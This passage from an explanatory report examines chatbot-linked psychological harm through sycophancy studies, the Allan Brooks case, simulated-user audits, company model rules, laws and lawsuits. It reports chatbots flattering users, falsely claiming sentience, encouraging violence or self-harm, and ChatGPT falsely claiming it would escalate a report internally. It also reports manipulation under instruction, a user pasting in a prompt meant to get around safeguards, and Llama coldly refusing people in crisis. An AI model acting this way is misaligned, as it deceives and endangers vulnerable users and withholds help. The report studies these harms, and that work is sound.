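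Sycophancy was the chatbots' most common behavior. The paper puts it at more than 70% of their messages in one passage and more than 80% in another. In 37.5% of messages the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% it claimed or implied that it was sentient. The chatbots often restated what the user had said, extended it, and told the user how unusual and important it was. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages.

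The chatbots were unreliable in a crisis. They discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of the 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, and encouraged or assisted self-harm after about 10%. They discouraged violence after only 17% of the 82 violent messages. The paper gives both a third and 17% as the rate at which they encouraged it. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested he bring her back first, then take revenge with her beside him. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

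Conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Claims of sentience and of grand significance were also associated with longer conversations. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking. Absorption could also explain the pattern, since someone who is already absorbed is more likely both to declare love and to keep writing.

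The sample cannot show how delusional spirals differ from ordinary heavy use. The participants had volunteered because they felt harmed, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. GPT-4o presumably flattered many people who came to no harm, so the high rate of sycophancy may reflect the model's general behavior more than anything specific to delusional spirals. A comparison would need logs from people who used the same model just as heavily and stayed well. The researchers also had no diagnoses or medical records.

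### Allan Brooks's three weeks in May 2025

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from near Toronto, had no history of mental illness. He talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days, an average of more than 14 hours a day, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

Futurism reports that Brooks first asked ChatGPT for recipes and financial advice, and that he had been through a divorce during which he liquidated his business. The spiral started with a question about pi, after his eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about it. Brooks came to believe that he had found a formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam.

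The fate of the world soon seemed to depend on Brooks. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of transcripts of his conversations with ChatGPT. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) writes that ChatGPT urged Brooks to report security flaws to the US National Security Agency and treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die.

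Brooks had doubts and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, but it reassured him every time. Fortune (2025) reports that another chatbot, Google's Gemini, finally helped him break free. Gemini had not been part of the three-week conversation that built up the idea. Longreads (2025) cites Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, as saying that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that they have wandered into absurd territory.

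When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", which it had no way of doing. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which first explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. The experience left him shaken and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder. He helped found a support group. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man called James who was still trying to rescue his own chatbot when he read about Brooks and recognised himself in the story.

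Brooks's case shows that a person without a psychiatric history can get into a spiral, but not that agreement was the only cause. Fourteen hours a day leaves little time for sleep, and severe sleep loss can itself bring on psychotic symptoms. His case is not independent of the chat-log study, because he helped Moore and colleagues find participants.

### Patient records, news reports and the October 2026 paper

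Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark screened the health records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness for signs of harm from chatbots, according to Fortune (2026). Moore and colleagues report that what appears to be the same study found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. That is fewer than one in a thousand, but it doesn't measure the risk to chatbot users, because many of the patients may never have used a chatbot, and records mention one only if somebody brought it up and a clinician wrote it down.

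Intense use was common in the cases of psychiatric harm that Chung et al. (2026) examined from news reports. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises their 36 cases and notes that the harm followed anywhere from less than 48 hours to several months of use. Journalists mostly report the worst outcomes, especially suicides of young people, and Chung and colleagues say that such reports cannot establish what caused those outcomes.

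In October 2026, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* that extensive chatbot use could be linked to "severe negative outcomes". The article's full headline presented this as a new research finding. The paper behind it, *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026), contains no new data. Its sentence about severe outcomes lists addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms, harmful advice and self-harm. The paper cites earlier work for that sentence, so treating it as further evidence of harm would count the same evidence twice.

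The paper adds an account of how people come to rely on chatbots emotionally. Maurich Novelli and colleagues, like Cai and colleagues, trace excessive agreement to how developers train the models. They also stress that the relationship is one-sided, because the user confides in something that cannot be held responsible for its replies. They describe some of their proposed mechanisms as hypotheses that still need testing. They want people to treat chatbots as tools. They accept that chatbots can help, and cite a randomised trial in which a specially trained one reduced depression.

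### Tests with simulated users

Researchers cannot ethically assign vulnerable people to weeks of conversation with a harmful chatbot, so they have used language models to play the users. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 rewrote each case in five versions for each of 24 combinations of age, sex and income, producing 2,160 scenarios.

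GPT-5 also wrote the user's messages in advance and had the user get worse in stages. Four models answered them, for a total of 157,054 turns. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply made further harm less or more likely. Excluding the opening messages, it classed 53% of replies as helpful, 37% as harmful and 10% as neither. The table shows the shares at the first and fourth stages.

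| Model | Stage 1: helpful | Stage 1: harmful | Stage 4: helpful | Stage 4: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 21% | 93% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 51% | 68% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 41% | 49% | 26% |
| Euryale, popular for role-play | 26% | 55% | 27% | 61% |

Every model except Euryale did clearly better once the crisis was obvious. However, the suicide scenarios had only three stages, so the two halves of the table cover slightly different problems. One simulated user gave an early sign of possible suicide preparation by describing putting passwords and documents in order for a niece, and Gemma called this practical and brave.

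Some of the harmful replies openly agreed with the user, but the largest group, 35%, played down the user's distress. GPT-5-mini may have rated the replies too harshly, because its input included how each scenario was supposed to end. The user's messages were written beforehand and showed the user deteriorating whatever the chatbot replied, so the study measures the quality of the replies but not their effect on the user.

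In a second audit, SIM-VAIL, the simulated user could react to the chatbot's replies. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combined five vulnerabilities with six things a user might want, such as approval for a risky plan, to create 30 simulated users. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user in three conversations with each of nine models. The 810 conversations lasted up to ten turns, and Claude models rated how concerning the replies were on a scale from 1 to 10.

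- **By model:** Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.0, followed by GPT-5 with 3.0. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, but not in the case of Grok.
- **By vulnerability:** Scores were highest for users with signs of psychosis or mania, lower for depression and insecure attachment, and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder.
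- **By the user's goal:** The models did worst when users glorified extreme states, sought emotional dependence or wanted help with risky actions. They did best when users wanted reassurance.

Claude might have scored best partly because Claude models played both the user and the judge. When Weilnhammer and colleagues gave both roles to GPT-5, Claude's score rose to 1.9. That was still lower than the other models' scores, but those came from the original audit. They also had 27 clinicians rate some of the replies. The clinicians agreed with the automated judge slightly more than with one another, though neither agreement was strong. The senior author works for Microsoft, whose Copilot was not among the nine chatbots.

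Scores rose as the conversations went on, fastest for mania and psychosis. The simulated users were told to provoke failures, so the results do not show how often such exchanges happen in ordinary use, as the University of Oxford cautions in its summary. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one. The chatbot's next five replies scored about 0.4 points lower on average, a small improvement that showed no clear sign of fading.

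Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (*AI Psychosis*, 2026) studied longer conversations of 34 turns. They had a language model imitate 1,166 people who posted often in Reddit communities about paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality, and others who posted about subjects such as cooking and physics. A classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. With GPT-5 as the chatbot, the first group's scores averaged 0.75 and rose over the conversation, while the second group's averaged 0.37 and fell slightly. Expressions of doubt that reality was real increased the most.

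A model imitating paranoid posts might drift in this direction with any partner, and the study has no human partner for comparison. However, when the researchers gave the chatbot the user's current score at every turn, the scores fell instead of rising. The chatbot's replies therefore affected the conversation, at least between two language models. The classifier was trained on posts from the same kinds of communities, so its scores may partly reflect the topic.

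Simulated users are useful for comparing models on the same problem and for testing a fix before anyone is at risk. But they can't lose sleep, miss work or mention the conversation to a sceptical friend. Simulations can't show how many people will become ill, or whether a reply that scores badly would have hurt a particular person.

### Agreement and attack compared

The harmful conversations of 2025 and 2026 share several features with the interrogations and prisons described earlier, though their tone was the opposite.

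| Feature | Attack | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Interrogations behind proven false confessions averaged 16 hours. | Brooks spent 300 hours, but some reported cases took less than two days. |
| Isolation | Captors separated prisoners from anyone who might support them. | Users may withdraw from other people by choice. |
| Exclusive trust | Detectives claimed to have evidence that outweighed the suspect's memory. | Chatbots claimed to understand users as nobody else did. |
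| Personal memory | Murray's lawyer attacked opinions from the student's own essay. | Chatbots built on users' own ideas and hopes. |
| Wish to leave | The target usually wanted the conversation to end. | The user usually wanted it to continue. |
| Early signs | Anger, shame or fear | Often excitement or affection |

A chatbot's agreement can isolate a user even when no one intends it to. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found nine articles that warned of emotional dependence, with social withdrawal among its possible results. Some companion apps also discourage people from leaving, but a user who believes that the world depends on the next message will probably stay without that pressure.

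Trust seems to explain much of the harm in both kinds of conversation. Peter Reilly doubted his own memory because he believed in the lie detector, and Brooks dismissed his doubts because he believed that ChatGPT could tell whether his formula worked. Each asked a source he trusted what was true and got a false answer. Hostility was not necessary, as the false-memory experiments with polite chatbots had already shown.

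It is harder to say whether agreement is more dangerous than hostility. The chatbot cases with the worst reported outcomes mostly involve agreement, but agreeable chatbots are far more common than hostile ones. The number of cases is therefore weak evidence of the risk per hour of conversation, and measuring that risk would require a direct comparison. Agreement is clearly worse for safety in one respect, because its early effects are pleasant and users are unlikely to complain about them. In the study of Claude conversations, users gave the riskier conversations better ratings.

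Agreement and attack can also occur together. A chatbot that supports a user's suspicions about a relative agrees with the user and attacks the relative, who isn't there to answer.

### When resisting delusions becomes confrontation

Chatbots are unlikely to remove delusions by contradicting them, because the standard psychiatric definition, which Moore and colleagues quote, describes delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. A chatbot that argues with a user night after night also turns the exchange into a sustained adversarial conversation.

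Clinicians generally advise against both confirming a delusion and attacking it directly. In cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, the therapist takes the person's distress seriously, asks how they reached the belief, and looks with them at other explanations. Moore and colleagues similarly distinguish between discussing thoughts of suicide or violence, which can help, and indulging the fantasy, which may make things worse. Abruptly telling someone that they are ill may insult a healthy person or lead a paranoid one to conclude that the chatbot has joined the conspiracy.

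Cold replies can also do harm. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues identified a group of 810 harmful replies, nearly all from Llama, that mostly just repeated "I can't help with that" to users in crisis. Maurich Novelli and colleagues quote a user on being turned away by an AI after showing strong emotion: "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people."

A familiar chatbot that suddenly changes may do more harm than one that was cold from the start. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* warns that people may grieve when a supportive AI disappears or deteriorates, and that the danger may be greater for those with a delusional attachment. Several people in Moore's study feared that a company would erase a chatbot they believed was conscious, and this seemed to feed their delusions about AI developers. Someone with such beliefs can see a safer model as proof that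 the company has silenced a friend. One person in the study had a chatbot write a message meant to restore its personality despite the safeguards, and pasted it into new conversations.

Complaints that chatbots have become accusing, or too quick to suggest mental illness, are hard to assess because these audits were not designed to count false alarms. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did not rate replies to the opening messages, in which users showed no sign of crisis, and they counted referrals to professional help as an improvement. A model that sent everyone to a doctor might have scored well. Weilnhammer and colleagues included healthy users, who received less concerning replies, but did not report how often the chatbots treated them as ill. In the study by Shimgekar and colleagues, a user who felt rebuked and changed the subject would have counted as a success. Measuring overcorrection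 would require users with strange but harmless interests, such as novelists, religious believers and amateur physicists.

Plain disagreement can still help. Brooks had been asking for it for three weeks, and an opinion from Gemini helped him get free. But he already had doubts and had sought that opinion himself. Someone without doubts might take the same answer as an attack.

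## Company rules and laws that apply to AI pressure on users

No university today would approve Henry Murray's plan to invite students to a discussion and have a lawyer insult them instead, but the rules that would prevent it mostly apply to academic researchers. A company that offers a chatbot to the public is subject to its own published rules of conduct and to various laws, few of which deal with hostile conversation.

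### What researchers owe the people they upset

In the United States, most federal agencies apply the Common Rule to research on people that they fund or conduct. An ethics board must approve a study before it starts. Researchers must tell participants the purpose, the procedure, the expected length and the foreseeable risks, and that they can stop at any time without penalty. The board can waive some of these disclosures if the study poses only minimal risk, which means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily face in daily life or routine tests.

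The American Psychological Association's ethics code is stricter about deception, allowing it only if the study has significant value and no honest method would work. Psychologists may not deceive anyone about research that they can reasonably expect to cause severe emotional distress. Afterwards, they must explain any deception, let participants withdraw their data, and try to reduce any harm they learn of. An experiment in which a computer leaves someone out of a ball game can meet these conditions, but one in which a trusted assistant secretly tries to humiliate someone probably can't.

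The Common Rule does not require researchers to screen participants for psychiatric problems, but review boards must check that studies include extra safeguards for people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children and prisoners. Researchers who plan to upset participants often exclude anyone with a history of mental illness. This protects those people during the study, but it also means that the study can't show how they would have reacted.

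Rules on human-subjects research mostly do not cover consumer chatbots. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and selling conversations does not meet that definition. A company that gives half its customers a colder chatbot to see whether they stay longer is running an experiment in the ordinary sense, but this usually does not meet the definition either.

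For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the mix of emotional posts that 689,003 users saw. The journal that published the results in 2014 later printed an expression of concern about consent. The journal also noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's rules do not allow undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

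In one version, a second model first guessed the target's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that the reply could use these details. The researchers falsely told that model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers replied to critics that they had checked every comment before posting it, that the forum's members came to be challenged, and that telling them about the experiment would have ruined it. They are probably right about the last point, but the members had agreed to argue with people who were who they said they were. Someone who describes their own assault in reply to an invented survivor has disclosed something they might not have told a machine.

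A university ethics committee reviewed the project in 2024 and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. There were no consequences until the moderators told their members about the project in April 2025. Reddit then banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the university warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, and the team decided not to publish.

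In their draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. They did not measure distress, so the experiment is not evidence about psychological harm. A platform could run a similar test on its own users under its terms of service, without asking an ethics committee.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The current edition, announced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, was reorganised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that wears a user down until they stop trusting their own judgement would violate it, even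 if the chatbot stayed polite.

The firmest commitment on manipulation already appeared in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Under its red lines, which apply to every use of its models, OpenAI will not allow the models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that edition with the newer one and found the red lines unchanged.

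Under the chain of command, which Mowshowitz also found fundamentally unchanged, an app developer's instructions outrank those of its users. OpenAI justifies this latitude by saying it expects developers who impose overly restrictive rules to lose customers. That may work for restrictions, which users notice, but it works badly for a hidden instruction to undermine the user's confidence, because people can't shop around to avoid something they don't know about. The red line should override such an instruction, but only if the model recognises it as manipulation, which it may not do if the instruction is worded as "keep the customer engaged".

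Users can ask for harshness, because much of the guidance on tone has the lowest level of authority and a request can override it implicitly. OpenAI's example is a user who permits swearing by asking for a realistic pirate. The February 2025 edition told models not to belittle or guilt-trip people, but let users request a brutal roast.

The rules are less clear about what the model should do when the roast starts to hurt. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the new edition tells the model to consider how users might feel on reflection, for example about an angry e-mail they are about to send. The model can raise the point but must not treat its prediction as the user's decision. This protects users from having a model decide what they really want, but it leaves a lot to the model's judgement when someone keeps asking for more abuse while sounding worse and worse. Mowshowitz complains that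 many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

The October 2025 revision extended the self-harm guidance for users in distress to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added that models should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance. In December 2025, OpenAI added four commitments for teenage users, including encouraging offline relationships and putting safety first even when it conflicts with other goals. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a further revision on 18 August 2026, which clarified what kinds of relationship a model may have with a teenager.

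### Anthropic's constitution and Google's threshold

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make sense where their absence would invite manipulation.

The constitution sets some firm limits on operators, the businesses that build products on Claude. Operators can restrict what Claude does, but may not turn it against its users. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should not manipulate users against their own interests by inventing urgency, exploiting their emotions or threatening them. It should also ignore instructions to demean users in ways they would not want. That wording leaves room for users who do want such treatment, and the constitution lets users ask for blunt or harsh feedback. They can also ask Claude to stop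 suggesting professional help, provided there are no signs of risk.

Of the three companies, Anthropic deals most directly with operators who use a model against its users. Its definition of manipulation is also the easiest to apply to a hostile argument. Claude may influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument and accurate appeals to emotion. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. This test rules out a secret campaign to wear the user down but can allow harsh criticism that the user has asked for.

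Anthropic's usage policy applies to its customers, not to the model. It bans harassment and the promotion of self-harm, and it requires consumer-facing chatbots to tell people they are talking to AI. Anthropic's own app is for adults only, but Claude's constitution still directs it to consider that a user might be a child, without guessing users' ages from thin evidence.

Google DeepMind's best-known rule on the subject is in its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In September 2025, the company added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A chatbot driving one person to despair would fall far below that threshold. For everyday conduct, Google has separate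 guidelines for its Gemini app and a prohibited-use policy for customers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Red line against using its models for it | Claude may persuade only by legitimate means | Capability threshold for severe, large-scale harm |
| Requested harshness | Users can ask for it | Users can ask for blunt or harsh feedback | Outside the framework |
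| Distressed users | No encouragement of self-harm, delusions or isolation | Claude must always give basic safety information when a life is at risk | App guidelines against encouraging self-harm |
| Minors | Separate principles for under-18s | App for adults only | App open to children with supervised accounts |
| Operators against users | Developers outrank users, within the red lines | Operators may restrict Claude but not turn it on users | Policy bans using the models to harass or bully |

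All of these documents describe intentions, and the companies can rewrite them at any time. OpenAI stated in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics on members of the public when Google DeepMind's researchers told it to. The documents are most useful as a standard that outsiders can use to judge a transcript.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

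Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two of its bans are relevant to AI pressure on users.

The first covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique aims to distort a person's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

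Suppose a companion app tells a lonely user every night that her friends despise her, and she eventually buys a year's subscription. The technique is manipulative, and she may well not have made that decision otherwise, but the price of a subscription is probably not significant harm. If she also breaks with her friends and stops taking her medication, the case for applying the ban is much stronger. If she instead buys nothing and changes nothing but lies awake for a month feeling worthless, the harm is serious. However, it is hard to identify a decision that led to it, so the ban may not apply.

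The second ban covers AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It does not require deception, but the requirement of significant harm still applies. A long-term mental illness can count as a disability. But vulnerability to a hostile chatbot is often temporary, and a recent bereavement or a week without sleep does not fit any of the three categories well.

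Neither ban requires proof that the company meant to cause harm, which matters because models can become manipulative without being instructed to. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission counts psychological harm and tells regulators to consider how severe it is, how long it lasts and how it accumulates. Regulators would still find it hard to prove that the chatbot caused the harm, and the research described so far seldom allows such proof even for groups of people.

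### American laws on companion chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations, but not customer-service bots. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it isn't one. Operators must also have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express thoughts of either to crisis services.

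If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This gives companies a reason to comply, although $1,000 is small compared with the cost of a lawsuit.

The California law regulates procedures, so it is easier to enforce than the European bans. A court can check whether an operator published a protocol without deciding what caused a user's breakdown. But a chatbot could insult a user every evening for a year without breaking these rules, as long as it never encouraged self-harm and gave the crisis number when required. There is also little evidence that a break reminder would have helped someone as absorbed as Allan Brooks.

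New York has had a similar law since November 2025, with reminders for adults as well. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy. Washington State's 2026 law, which takes effect in January 2027, comes closest to regulating pressure itself. For minors, it bars techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with a chatbot, such as simulating loneliness or guilt when the user tries to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found nearly the same tactics in companion apps. The law does not protect adults from these tactics, although all the participants in that study were adults.

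These laws mainly address chatbots that are too affectionate. Legislators have paid less attention to hostile ones, presumably because the known deaths and breakdowns mostly involved chatbots that agreed with users.

### Why coercive control does not fit a machine

The law in England and Wales already recognises that words repeated for long enough can do serious harm. Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes controlling or coercive behaviour in a close relationship a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that one person repeatedly or continuously behaved this way towards another, that the two were personally connected, that the behaviour had a serious effect, and that the offender knew or ought to have known it would.

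A serious effect means that the victim feared violence on at least two occasions, or suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially affected their usual daily activities. The second version describes the harm of a long hostile conversation better than Article 5 does, because it covers the whole pattern of behaviour and does not require the victim to have made any particular decision.

The other parts of the offence exclude chatbots. The offender must be a person, and software is not legally a person. The offender and victim must be partners, former partners or relatives, or share responsibility for a child, and a user who calls a chatbot their husband does not meet that definition. A court would also have to apply the "ought to know" test, which was written for people, to a chatbot.

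A man who set up an AI agent to send his former wife demeaning messages every night could be guilty in the same way as if he had typed them himself. If the sender and victim had never been close, prosecutors could use the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, which requires a course of conduct but no relationship. The case is harder if a company's product becomes abusive without anyone intending it, and the victim would then have to rely on consumer or negligence law.

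### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

American states have used consumer law. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The eight complaints should therefore not count as eight independent investigations.

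The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not. They allege that ChatGPT has promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They call its sycophancy and imitation of human feeling deliberate manipulation to keep people using it. Arizona adds that ChatGPT has at times discouraged teenagers from confiding in parents, friends or the authorities, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). If the transcripts confirm this, it would be the kind of isolation that made thought reform effective.

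Deliberate manipulation will be harder to prove than sycophancy, because training on users' ratings can produce sycophancy without anyone intending it. In March 2026 OpenAI committed to optimising for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Internal documents might show whether it kept that commitment.

*OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) lists the laws behind four of the suits. Nearly all are consumer protection or deceptive trade laws. The states have chosen the easier case, because such laws generally let a state win by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that the product caused any particular death. If the states win, the rulings will show that OpenAI's safety claims were misleading, but they will be much weaker evidence of how often ChatGPT harms people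 or by what mechanism.

OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lack. It said that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The statement, printed in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), also mentions parental controls and break reminders. In August, OpenAI had also launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections on subjects such as suicide.

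That launch complicates the case because, as Fortune notes, all the states' examples may date from before August. The states reply that the current version may be no safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the teen protections did not work as intended. But the states also overstate their case. West Virginia's attorney general said there were "no guardrails" for conversations about suicide, whereas, according to Bernard and Hendrix, the states object in their complaints that some guardrails are easy to get around.

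The Florida Attorney General (2026) had sued first, filing a complaint against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* lists product-liability and tort claims alongside the consumer claims. Product-liability and tort claims generally require proof that the product caused harm, so Florida's case could test the evidence on causation more directly. OpenAI has tried to keep the case away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. California sued in November over deceptive safety claims and models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

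By early December, no court had tested the allegations in the eight October suits. The organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four private suits on the same day the states filed theirs, after a dozen earlier ones, and many of these are now being heard together in a single California proceeding. Private suits may produce better evidence about individuals, because the plaintiffs will probably have to show a court whole conversations and medical histories to win, which is more than researchers have had for most of the reported cases.

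## What a model should do during an adversarial conversation

Lawsuits and fines come after the harm, but a model can lower the risk beforehand by how it sets up, conducts and ends an argument. Nobody has tested the full sequence of safeguards in a hostile conversation. The evidence for individual safeguards comes mostly from interrogation, therapy and friendlier chatbots, and some are based on reasoning alone. The safeguards apply when a user has asked for an opponent, since a model otherwise has no reason to be hostile.

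### Before the argument

Someone who types "tear this apart" may want to find the weaknesses in an essay before an examiner does, or may feel worthless and want the model to agree, so the model should ask what the criticism is for. An attack probably hurts less when the target understands its purpose, as it did for the OSS candidates who realized the staff were acting.

The question takes the user one message to answer, and people who like bluntness may find it tiresome. A model can skip it when criticizing a cover letter, but not when criticizing something the user lives by. The user's answer can also change, since someone ready for criticism at the first message may not be ready by the fifteenth.

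The model and the user should also agree on the subject and on how harsh the criticism may be. Cai and colleagues, whose conditions for hostile AI are consent, context and framing, describe designs in which the hostility builds to a climax and the system says what the user most fears to hear. A general-purpose chatbot should instead keep the hostility at a steady level, because users cannot agree to a climax they cannot foresee. Criticising "the author of this essay" instead of "you" may also soften the attack.

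Limits make an adversarial conversation somewhat less realistic. A witness preparing for a hostile cross-examination needs surprises, although the witness can agree to them in advance. Limits are also less clear when the subject is personal, because it is hard to criticise the belief that nobody needs friends without commenting on the friendless person who holds it.

If the target is someone other than the user, the model should refuse to wear that person down. The target hasn't agreed to any of it and may not be able to get away. Scott Shambaugh, for example, could not get away when an AI agent attacked him in public. The model should not help a user send an ex-partner fifty cruel messages, but it can help with one firm complaint. It should also refuse an operator's hidden instruction to undermine the operator's own customers.

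A model may take this too far and refuse to write satire or fair criticism of a politician. It may also miss a real case, such as when a user pastes in an ex-partner's diary and claims to have written it. The model cannot check who wrote it, but it will do less damage if it criticises only the claims in the diary.

### During the argument

The model should attack the user's claims rather than their character. A user can act on "your second premise contradicts your conclusion" but not on "you are a shallow person." Attacking character also carries a known risk, since confrontational groups lowered inmates' self-esteem in one of the Canadian prison trials.

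Challenging a painful belief may help someone, even if it is uncomfortable. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which people had one session with a chatbot that challenged their beliefs. A week later, their distress had fallen more than a control group's, and a smaller advantage seemed to remain after a month. Some participants found the directness uncomfortable, and others valued it. The control group only filled in assessments, so the trial can't show whether the challenge helped or just the conversation. The result is still a reason not to treat every uncomfortable reply as harmful.

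Users who asked for insults will get fewer than they wanted. The rule can also fail even when the model insults no one, because heavy sarcasm about an idea can feel like contempt for the person who had it.

**Private disclosures.** The model should not use anything the user confided for another reason against them in the argument. Murray's lawyer did harm with only a short essay to draw on. This rule makes the model less candid, because some disclosures are relevant to the argument. For example, a user who defends total self-reliance may once have mentioned going months without talking to anyone. The model can ask whether the user wants to discuss it. A disclosure about suicidal thoughts has no place in the argument, but it should still make the model more careful.

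**Authority and evidence.** A model should never invent a study or a record, or claim a power it does not have. People often cannot tell when a claim is false, as Peter Reilly's confession and the experiments on political persuasion showed.

A model that claims abilities it doesn't have can also hurt people who are trying to get help, as when ChatGPT falsely assured Allan Brooks that it had reported his case. Adler recommends giving a model an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly.

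A model that argues honestly is a less formidable opponent, and some exercises need made-up facts. A mock trial, for example, can use invented evidence if both sides know it is invented. Models also make false claims by mistake, which is a harder problem. Making fewer claims in each reply would give the user time to check them, though a debater training for speed may find that too easy.

When the user makes a good point, the model should admit it. Conceding gives the user back some control, and lack of control was one of the two conditions linked to the largest rises in cortisol. This benefit is inferred from other tasks, and nobody has tested whether concessions make arguing with a chatbot less stressful. Sycophantic models concede too much, so the model should say exactly which point it accepts and why.

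**Distress across turns.** Signs of distress are easier to miss when they come one at a time. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) reports that three assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when a user's messages arrived as a single prompt, 50% when the same messages formed a five-turn conversation, and 41.7% when each message arrived separately. A model could therefore reread all of the user's messages together every few turns.

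Anger alone is weak evidence of harm in an argument. More worrying signs are when a user stops defending the claim and starts condemning themselves, concedes everything at once, or mentions not sleeping or seeing no point in things. These signs are plausible, but nobody has validated them for debates, and a quiet user may show none of them. The model can check in with one plain question, such as whether the user still wants to go on. This interrupts the exercise, but the most successful leader in the Stanford encounter groups relied on such questions.

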